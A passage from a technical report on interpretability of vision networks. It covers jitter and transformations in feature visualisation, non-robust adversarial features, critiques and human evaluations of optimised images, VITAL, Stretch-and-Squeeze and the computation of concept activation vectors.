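The effect of jitter is easy to calculate for a very simple unit. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a unit sits at one fixed position and its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels. We show it a wave, cos(wi), where i numbers the pixels and w is the frequency, and average over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixel:

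[cos(w(i − 1)) + cos(wi) + cos(w(i + 1))] / 3 = cos(wi) · (1 + 2 cos w) / 3

So jitter multiplies the unit's response to the wave by (1 + 2 cos w)/3.

| Distance between crests | Factor |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | −0.33 |
| 3 pixels | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 |

A stripe pattern that repeats every two pixels keeps a third of its strength, with light and dark swapped, while a 32-pixel wave keeps about 99 per cent. Broad shapes therefore grow faster than fine ones, as they do with weighted Fourier coefficients. The filter is slightly uneven because it removes three-pixel waves completely but not the finer two-pixel stripes.

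For this unit, averaging over shifts is the same as blurring its weights, and wider shifts blur them more. With all 33 shifts from −16 to 16 pixels, every wave in the table falls to about 3 per cent or less. If all units worked like this one, the jitter in the 2017 recipe would remove almost everything they respond to.

Many units don't need a pattern to be in an exact position. For example, a unit might add the squared responses of two wave detectors a quarter of a wave apart. As the stripes move, one square gains what the other loses, because cos² + sin² = 1, so the total stays the same however fine the stripes are. Jitter, which randomly shifts the image during optimisation, therefore penalises patterns that excite the unit only in an exact position, rather than fine detail as such.

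### Jitter and whole channels

*Feature Visualization* made most of its images by maximising whole channels. If a channel's filter moves across the image one pixel at a time, shifting the image by one pixel shifts all the channel's activations by one position. Their sum stays the same, except for small changes at the edges, so the objective is insensitive to shifts even without jitter.

In real networks, many layers move their filters two pixels at a time. In layer mixed4b of GoogLeNet, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the input. Shifting the image by 16 pixels leaves the sum almost unchanged, but shifting it by 5 changes how it lines up with the grid of positions, and jitter averages over these alignments.

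Jitter also evens out the checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Suppose the overlap between filter positions gives four neighbouring pixels gradients of 2, 1, 2 and 1. After a shift of one pixel, the same pixels receive 1, 2, 1 and 2. Each pixel receives 1.5 on average over the two steps, so the checkerboard doesn't build up. When the target is a channel, jitter therefore mainly removes artefacts of the stride grid. This loses little useful information, since objects in photographs can fall anywhere on that grid.

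Summing a channel's activations doesn't make the result invariant to rotation or scaling, so these transformations can still suppress something that the channel responds to.

### Sparse autoencoders and compressed images

Researchers have since applied random transformations to targets other than single units. *SALVE* trained a sparse autoencoder on a late layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and optimised images for individual autoencoder features. At every step, the program added a 16-pixel grey border, shifted the image by 8 pixels, scaled and rotated it by random amounts, and cropped it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. For one feature, the initial noise turned into round shapes and then into objects textured like golf balls.

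The chosen layer averages each channel over all positions, so by the argument above, shifts would hardly have affected this objective anyway. The program also used two penalties, so the picture alone can't show how much the transformations helped. *SALVE* separately tested whether its features matter to the classifier by shrinking each weight in the final layer according to how strongly a "church" feature contributed to the corresponding activation. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero while the other classes hardly changed, and this held across ten initialisations of the autoencoder. The result supports the feature's importance but doesn't test whether a picture shows it correctly.

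Szokalski and Modrzejewski transformed the compressed image code of Stable Diffusion instead of the pixels. This makes sense only if the code keeps roughly the same layout as the picture, which they say modern encoders largely do. They compared four strengths:

| Level | Jitter | Rotation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

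The jitter values aren't directly comparable with those in the 2017 recipe, because one position in the code corresponds to about eight pixels in the picture. A jitter of 16 therefore moves the picture by about 128 pixels, a quarter of the width of a standard 512-pixel image.

For most of the six raw channels, level 1 gave the best picture. Level 0 left dense, repeating artefacts, and levels 2 and 3 tended to wash out the structure. Channel 19, for example, showed clear hills and trees at level 1 but only abstract colour at level 3. The six autoencoder features were less consistent. Two had no clear best level, one looked best at level 2, and others looked good at two quite different levels. The researchers chose level 1 for everything, which is a sensible default but not the best setting for every target.

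Strong transformations changed the visualisation of feature 14 from a muddy crowd to cables, as the penalty on the image's statistics had done earlier. Two unrelated techniques therefore produced cables, which match the dataset images, so the crowd was probably a poor local maximum that the transformations helped the search escape.

### Texture, angle, size and position

Using random transformations assumes that the unit's response doesn't depend on the changes they make, so they are most likely to mislead when a unit responds to something precise.

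Random transformations can preserve fine texture that frequency penalties remove. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents jitter, rotation and scaling as an alternative to these penalties. In the diffusion study, the visualisation of channel 26 lost its feathers under any total variation penalty and looked best with mild transformations. A plausible reason is that the channel responds to feathers wherever they lie, like the unit with two detectors.

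Long runs of fine parallel lines are more vulnerable to rotation. If stripes repeat every four pixels across a patch 40 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves the ends of the patch by about 1.7 pixels, nearly half the distance from one stripe to the next. A detector that depends on the whole pattern lining up would lose much of its response, even though the angle has hardly changed.

Broad patterns can tolerate such small rotations. Feature 9984 in the diffusion study responds to pictures composed along a diagonal from top left to bottom right, and its optimised images showed strokes in that direction under rotations of up to 5 degrees. With rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, the strokes would range from horizontal to vertical. Optimising the average response would then favour patterns with no particular angle, and the image could lose the diagonal direction that defines the feature.

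Random scaling could also hide a channel's preference for one size. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied channels that respond to the same pattern at different sizes. Each block of ResNet18 adds its input to the result of its own computation. In 77 channels across four blocks, the input preferred a smaller version of a pattern, the computed part responded more when Longon enlarged that version to twice its size, and the sum responded about equally to the images optimised for each part. The optimised images show the size difference clearly. Longon used nearly the same settings as *Feature Visualization*, and scaling by 5 per cent is too little to hide a twofold difference. Random scaling between half and double size could have hidden it.

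These preferences also seem to affect the network's behaviour. When Longon disabled the channels in two of the blocks, accuracy on enlarged photographs fell more than one would expect from disabling random channels, although the effect was small.

In the same study, Longon optimised an image for the neuron at the centre of each channel, but strong jitter did not reliably produce images that excited it. A neuron in an early layer responds to only a small patch of the image, so a shift of 16 pixels can move much of the pattern outside that patch. Longon therefore switched jitter off for the two earliest blocks studied and reduced it to 4 pixels in some later layers. The images became harder to interpret, but their activations became more accurate. Reducing jitter was the right choice for this study because it depended on comparing activations.

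An analyst can check whether a transformation is too strong by applying it to photographs that activate the unit. If the photographs still activate the unit after the same shifts and rotations but the suspicious pattern does not, the transformation has probably removed an artefact. If the photographs also stop activating the unit, the transformation is removing the feature. This check takes little extra work and sets a limit on transformation strength for each unit.

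### High-frequency patterns as learned features

The network responds to the noise that this report has so far treated as something to remove, and that response may be part of what the network learned.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of it is. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the small change to each image that most reduces y · f(x). "Robust" here refers to deliberate changes to the pixels, not to random shifts. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust, and they generally look like noise to people.

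To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each training image, changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned the image to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture that still looks like a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3 and 96.6 per cent after normal training.

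The fresh network must have learned this mostly from the tiny changes, because the visible objects had almost no connection with the new labels. What it learned also applied to untouched photographs. In a harder version, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so the visible objects consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 and 64.4 per cent.

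Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that force explanations to look natural hide features that are meaningful to the network, and they cite *Feature Visualization* as one example. They conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and easy for people to understand as long as the network relies on such features.

Researchers who began as sceptics replicated and extended the experiment's results, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On tissue slides, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. But the features were useful only while the images resembled the training data. Training that discouraged them cut accuracy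 from 89 to 76 per cent on the original slides, but raised it from 25 to 46 per cent on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones.

Not every adversarial pattern is a useful feature, however. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguished patterns that also affect other networks with the same design and training from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one network's weights. They altered adversarial images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, similar to the transformations used in feature visualisation. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for images designed not to fool the other networks, and 86 per cent of those images returned to the correct label.

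This weakens the objection of Ilyas and colleagues as it applies to random transformations, which in this experiment removed most of the quirks and kept most of the predictive patterns. Smoothness penalties and weighted Fourier coefficients suppress all fine detail, predictive or not, so they probably hide more of the predictive patterns. However, the network in this experiment had seen the same kinds of transformation in training, which encourages it to learn patterns that survive them. The experiment also used altered photographs, and images optimised from noise may behave differently.

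*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation for the noise. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, so activating one feature weakly activates others. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's activation, even though the target's own pattern is absent. An image that activated all 50 would look like a jumble of fragments.

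Gorton and Lewis found that, in small artificial networks, more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, where they showed only that sparse autoencoders reconstruct attack-resistant versions more accurately. This is indirect evidence that those versions have less superposition. If the superposition explanation is right, some of the noise in an optimised image comes from other features. That noise would be a real property of the network but would describe the target unit poorly, so an analyst would have good reason to remove it.

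Fine patterns can also affect how a network classifies ordinary photographs, in ways that depend on the patterns' exact position. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist attacks, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. The standard network alone was right on 5,002 images, and the resistant one alone on 2,140. Removing fine detail cut the standard network's accuracy on the first group from 100 to as little as 24 per cent, and raised it on the second from 0 to 32 per cent. Any disturbance would cause some of this change, because the standard network's accuracy on the two groups starts at 100 and 0 per cent by definition and can only move one way. Even so, fine detail clearly helps the network with some photographs and may mislead it on others.

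The researchers then moved the fine detail from images in the second group onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network made the same misclassification as before in only 0.17 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent when they put the detail back into its original image. Jitter would tend to suppress a pattern this dependent on its surroundings, but removing jitter would not help much, because the pattern has little effect outside its original photograph. To find such effects, an analyst has to test the network on photographs.

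## Whether optimised images explain the response to natural images

Photographs also provide a test of feature visualisation. If an optimised image excites a unit for the same reasons that photographs do, both should produce similar activations in the layers before that unit. Geirhos and colleagues compared these activations in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images.

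### Comparing activations layer by layer

The argument starts from the purpose of feature visualisation, which is to explain how a network responds to natural images. A good picture for the "cat" unit should therefore contain features that real cats have, such as paws, and should excite the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In Inception-V1, the optimised pictures mostly did not excite the same units. If this reasoning is right, the pictures do not explain how the network responds to photographs.

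The researchers chose the last layer because each of its units stands for one class, so it is clear which photographs belong to each unit. They drew ten classes at random and optimised ten pictures for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*. For comparison, they took ImageNet photographs of the same classes, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They examined 138 layers and sublayers.

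At each layer they compared pairs of images by Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because only the order counts, two images score 1 even if one activates every unit three times as strongly as the other.

Even photographs of a cat and an aeroplane have something in common, so the raw correlation means little by itself. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

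s = (v − d) / (c − d)

Here v is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, c is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and d is the correlation between photographs of different classes. With invented values of c = 0.40, d = 0.30 and v = 0.32, the scaled similarity is 0.2.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, optimised cat pictures resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza do. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised picture may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and colours, but they object to the low similarity in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to parts of objects.

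To check whether any unfamiliar image would score badly, the researchers recalculated c and d with photographs from ImageNet-V2, on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate, and NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than the optimised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that the optimised pictures may still be much further from the network's training data than anything in NINCO.

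### What the comparison can miss

*Feature Visualization* claims that its pictures explain how a network processes natural images, and also that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. A picture that isolates the cause should differ from a photograph. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most of the photographs that excite it show cows on grass. The correct picture shows only grass, so it won't excite the earlier units that respond to cows, and it may score lower than a picture of a cow in a field.

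Geirhos and colleagues use the same example to point out a limit of their test. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass without revealing that the unit ignores the cow. They conclude that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a picture to be trustworthy. The grass picture suggests that a high score isn't strictly necessary either.

A score somewhat below 1 is therefore not a serious problem. A score near 0 is more worrying, because even a picture that isolates the cause should share that cause with the photographs. But the score could be low even when the cause is shared, because the correlation covers every value in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest, and a class unit may depend on only a few of them. If the "cat" unit depends on 20 values out of 1,000 and the picture reproduces exactly those, the other 980 will still largely determine the correlation. The measure also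 compares activations position by position, so a picture full of cat faces matches poorly with photographs of one cat in the middle. Giving more weight to the activations on which the class unit depends would make the test fairer.

The evidence also comes from ten class units in one network, whereas analysts often visualise hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than this evidence supports. It supports only the claim that, for these class units, optimised images reach a high output through activations that differ from those of photographs over much of the network. Such an image is therefore a poor substitute for a photograph when tracing how Inception-V1 recognises a cat.

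### What a maximum reveals about a function

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues work out what a visualisation could guarantee if an ideal method always found the true maximum.

They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image x an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal feature visualisation method returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The analyst then tries to predict f(x) for a new image.

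Consider an image of one pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1, and two units:

f(x) = x²⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

Both units have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white, so their visualisations are identical. For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5), f is about 0.000001 and g is about 0.999999. The first unit responds only to nearly white pixels, and the second to nearly everything that isn't black. An analyst who sees only the visualisations has to make the same prediction for both units. Predicting 0.5 is wrong by almost 0.5 for each, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

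An analyst who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of function they consider, no method of predicting activation from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another of the same kind with the same visualisations, for which the analyst's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The researchers also ask whether the analyst can at least tell if the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

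| What the analyst knows about the function | Can predict its value, even roughly? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance, with L known | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of flat or evenly sloping pieces | No | No |
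| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Extra knowledge can narrow the possibilities without identifying the function. If the analyst knows that the function is convex, they can exclude g, which curves downwards. But x and x²⁰ both remain, and at x = 0.5 their values are 0.5 and almost 0. The error that the analyst can't rule out shrinks from half the range to a quarter.

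A limit on steepness helps only if it is tight. If a function of one pixel rises from 0 at black to 1 at white and its slope is at most 1, it must be a straight line. With a limit of 2, the function could stay at 0 until mid-grey and then rise to 1, or rise to 1 by mid-grey and stay there.

Once there are two pixels, the images that most and least activate a unit may not be enough to predict its response to other images, even if the unit computes a simple weighted sum. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and one unit computes 0.9 × left + 0.1 × (1 − right) while another computes 0.1 × left + 0.9 × (1 − right). Both respond most to white on the left and black on the right, and least to the reverse, but an all-white image gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation during the optimisation could make such sums predictable. A penalty on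 large pixel values, for example, makes the size of each pixel's change depend on its weight, whereas plain maximisation pushes every pixel to its limit.

### From worst cases to trained networks

The proofs show that a misleading counterpart exists for each unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces one, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, flat stretches joined by a slope, so a network could easily learn them.

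The proofs also measure the error at the worst possible input, and most possible inputs are random noise that no camera would produce. A method of interpreting visualisations could fail badly on such noise and still work on every photograph.

Explanations based on natural images face the same difficulty. Without assumptions about the unit, its activations on 1,000 photographs don't determine its activation on the next one. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to explanations based on the dataset images that activate a unit most strongly. Users of either method have to assume that a unit behaves in a fairly orderly way between the examples they have seen, and only experiments can show whether it does.

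Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units that compute simpler functions are easier for people to understand. If they are, people should do better on units whose gradient stays nearly constant, as it does for a weighted sum. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started the optimisation from 20 strongly exciting photographs per unit and measured the angle between successive gradients. Smaller angles in the first steps went with better human performance (a rank correlation of −0.36), but the relation weakened over the full 512 steps. A second measure, the distance of the optimisation path from a straight line, showed essentially no correlation with performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion when the two measures disagree.

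### Can people predict the response?

A more direct test is to have people use the pictures to make predictions. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on hidden units. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly excited a channel of GoogLeNet. The other gave a very low activation. As reference, they had nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, which were either optimised images or other photographs. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

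Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested whether the pictures help people identify the cause of a response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies, plus or minus two standard errors.

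| Experiment | Reference images | Optimised | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment (10 people) | 9 high, 9 low | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 | Close to 50 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment (23 people) | 9 high, 9 low | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 | – |
| The same second experiment | 1 high | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 | – |
| Covered photographs, online participants | 9 high | 67 ± 4 | 67 ± 3 | 60 ± 3 |
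| Covered photographs, two of the researchers | 9 high | 69 ± 5 | 73 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

In the first experiment the optimised pictures had a utility of about 32 percentage points, so they carry information about the response to photographs. This doesn't contradict the theorems because, as Geirhos and colleagues explain, a person can be right about one unit even though the same reasoning would fail for another unit with the same visualisations. The success rate suggests that, at least for extreme activations, such reasoning works for most units in GoogLeNet.

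Photographs did better still, with a utility of about 42 points. Participants were also more confident with them and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts had no significant advantage over lay people. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

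Photographs had an advantage in this task because the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how units behave on natural images. This is a fair defence of the photographs' usefulness, but it is less convincing on whether they identify what causes a unit to respond, because a participant can match cows with cows without noticing that the unit detects grass.

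Optimised images raised accuracy on the task with covered photographs by only seven percentage points, the same gain as reference photographs gave. If optimised images isolate causes, they should have had an advantage on this task. Mixing both kinds of reference image didn't raise accuracy further. Simple rules that use no reference images were nearly as accurate. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area.

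However, this is a weak test of the causal claim. A large square can't separate a dog's eye from the face around it, and even the researchers who designed the task rarely scored above 70 per cent. A task this hard for everyone leaves little room for a difference between methods to show. The study doesn't support the claim that optimisation isolates causes, but a finer test could still support it.

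The pictures don't seem to be more useful for larger networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Because earlier researchers had tuned the optimisation settings for GoogLeNet, the team stopped each search at a chosen relative activation instead of after a fixed number of steps.

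Photographs again helped more than optimised images in every network the team tested with both. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks were significantly more helpful than those from a standard ResNet-50, but still less helpful than photographs. Accuracy with photographs was about 80 per cent for all the networks, and it fell sharply when the team used less extreme test images. Knowing what excites a unit most therefore gives limited guidance about its ordinary responses, as the one-pixel example suggests.

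Experiments with people are slow, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, present a score for single units that correlates well with the human results. A workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports a new human experiment that validated the score's predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and how many distinct meanings it contains. Such scores let analysts survey far more units than volunteers could. But they estimate how easily people can understand a unit, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the resulting picture of the unit is correct.

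### Borrowing realism from a generator

If photographs are more helpful, one remedy is to make optimised pictures more like photographs. MACO does this by fixing how much of each frequency the image contains. A generator prior is much stronger. The generator, G, is a network trained on real images that turns a list of numbers, the code z, into a realistic image. The program searches for the best code instead of the best pixels:

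z* = argmax a(G(z))

and the visualisation is G(z*). Every candidate is something the generator can draw, so static rarely appears.

The main drawback, according to Görgün and colleagues, is that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. If the generator learned from photographs in which grass nearly always appears with cows, a search for the image that most excites the grass unit may return a cow in a field, even though the unit ignores the cow. The picture would also do well in the layer-by-layer comparison, because it resembles the photographs. Conversely, if the unit prefers a pattern that the generator can't draw, the analyst will never see it.

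### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the rival to MACO discussed earlier, is a method by Görgün and colleagues that doesn't use a generator. It optimises an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. The references are random photographs of the class for a class unit, and the small patches of training images that activate the unit most for a hidden unit.

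The matching works channel by channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations, sorted from lowest to highest, are (0, 0, 1, 5) for one reference image and (0, 2, 3, 7) for another. Their averages, (0, 1, 2, 6), are the targets. If the image being optimised has activations (4, 3, 5, 4.5), the program assigns the lowest target to the lowest activation, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on, which gives (1, 0, 6, 2). It then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between the activations and their targets.

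Here the channel was active at all four positions, as it would be in a picture full of repeated eyes, and the targets lower its activation at three of them. This is how VITAL discourages repetition. But the targets specify only how many strong activations there should be, not where, so the parts of an object can end up in the wrong arrangement. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in a Persian cat and trouble with complex scenes such as an ambulance.

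VITAL's results are much better than those of older methods. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs and 13 per cent of MACO's pictures. On the 90 hidden units where MACO's pictures had done much worse than the best photographs, VITAL's did slightly better than the photographs (0.56, where 0.5 means the two are equal).

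People also did better with VITAL in a test with 42 participants, based on the task with covered photographs. For hidden units, they answered correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. The last figure is far above the 67 per cent that Zimmermann and colleagues found for optimised pictures, so these nine units or their trials were probably easier, and the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

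For a class unit, nearly all of the guidance for a VITAL picture comes from the reference images. The basic objective contains neither the unit's activation nor its weights, and the analyst selects the reference images by their label. If two networks had identical earlier layers, but the "cow" unit depended on horns in one and on grass in the other, VITAL would produce the same picture for both.

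Görgün and colleagues showed that the references matter a great deal by adding photographs from other classes to the reference set and measuring how often ResNet50 and CLIP still recognised the intended class.

| Photographs added from other classes | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The researchers rightly present this as evidence that VITAL degrades gracefully. But the first column of results is a reason for caution, because ResNet50 still classified almost all the pictures as intended even though they had changed enough for CLIP to fail on many more of them. High accuracy in the network under study therefore can't show that a picture contains the right things. When the researchers chose all the references at random, without regard to the class or the unit, the pictures lost their coherence.

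For hidden units, the method chooses patches that excite the unit and also multiplies each earlier activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit's response. For a unit that detects beaks, this would remove the grass that appears in the background of many bird photographs. When the researchers also applied relevance scores to the class unit for the mushroom "agaric", the stem disappeared and the cap remained. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people find easy to interpret and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. If the relevance scores are accurate, the version with only the cap is the better explanation, even though the whole mushroom is easier to recognise.

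### Mapping what a unit ignores

Making optimised images more realistic doesn't solve the problem of the two one-pixel units, which have the same maximum but differ in how far their response extends from it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) measures that extent directly. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from an image that strongly excites a unit and searches for images that differ as much as possible from the first but keep the activation about the same.

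Such a search would distinguish the one-pixel units. If it started from white and kept the activation at 0.9 or more, it could darken the pixel only to about 0.995 for x²⁰, but to about 0.11 for 1 − (1 − x)²⁰.

In a real network, the analyst chooses the layer in which the images should differ. The program then searches for images that are far from the starting image in that layer but change the unit's activation little. It keeps each candidate unless another is better on one of these criteria and at least as good on the other. The search repeatedly varies the 4,096 numbers of a generator's code and selects the best results. It needs no gradients, so it could also work on biological neurons.

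Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 class units of an attack-resistant ResNet50. The new images differed more from the starting image in their pixels than typical ImageNet photographs differ from one another, yet the activation fell by only 34 per cent on average. The strongest rotations, shifts and rescalings they tried changed the pixels less but reduced the activation more. Analysts who use random transformations during optimisation are guessing which changes a unit tolerates, and these units better tolerated the changes the method produced.

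The changes that did not affect the units' responses depended on where the difference was maximised. Maximising it in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, in a middle layer texture and colour, and in a deep layer the viewpoint or the number of objects. A single optimised picture of a cup does not show which changes leave the response unaffected.

The researchers then asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. For the attack-resistant network, people recognised the ordinary optimised images about as well as natural photographs, but the Stretch-and-Squeeze images became harder to recognise when the search maximised differences in deeper layers. For a standard network, the Stretch-and-Squeeze images became easier to recognise. So two networks can differ in which image changes barely affect their responses, without this showing in the images that maximise those responses.

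Stretch-and-Squeeze also uses a generator. Optimised images for standard networks usually contain high-frequency patterns, but those from Stretch-and-Squeeze had none. Tausani and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator pulls the search strongly towards natural images. The method therefore maps a unit's invariances only within the set of images its generator can produce, and the unit may also be invariant to patterns outside that set.

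An analyst can estimate the influence of a generator or reference set by changing one thing at a time. Features that remain when the target changes to an unrelated unit probably come from the prior. Features that remain with another generator, or with reference images from a different source, are more likely to reflect the unit. But two generators trained on similar photographs can share a bias. If both always draw cows on grass, the analyst needs a photograph of an empty field to test whether the unit responds without the cow.

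## Concept activation vectors: two ways to compute a direction

The two common ways to compute a concept activation vector (CAV) can produce quite different vectors from the same photographs, sometimes different enough to reverse the conclusion about the concept's effect.

### From striped photographs to a score

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output. The procedure has six steps:

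1. Collect photographs of striped things, and random photographs for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length one. This is the CAV, v.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra logit changes as the activations move along v.
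6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the logit rises.

The network stays unchanged, and the striped photographs don't have to come from its training data. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. In a convolutional layer, the analyst joins the activations from all positions and channels into one vector, so a layer with 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels gives 100,352 numbers per photograph.

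The classifier in step 3 computes w · a + b from the activations a and labels a photograph "striped" if the result is positive. Its boundary is the set of points where w · a + b = 0. The weights w are perpendicular to that boundary, so step 4 only requires taking w from the trained classifier.

Step 5 gives the concept sensitivity. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. Then

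S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

with the limit taken as ε goes to zero. Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, −1) for one photograph, the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a small move towards "striped" raises the logit. For a second photograph with gradient (0.5, −1), it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the same move lowers the logit.

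The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If 45 of 50 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9, whether the 45 values are large or small. The score is also less informative than it looks when only a weighted sum separates a late layer from the logit. The gradient is then the same for every image, so every sensitivity has the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1.

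For many of their published results, Kim and colleagues replaced the random photographs with examples of rival concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures for stripes. Stripes then came out as important for zebras, and red for fire engines. In the model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade scored fairly high for the mild grade. The model did often grade mild cases too severely, which makes this finding more convincing than the zebra result, where everyone knew the answer beforehand.

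### Reading a concept and depending on it

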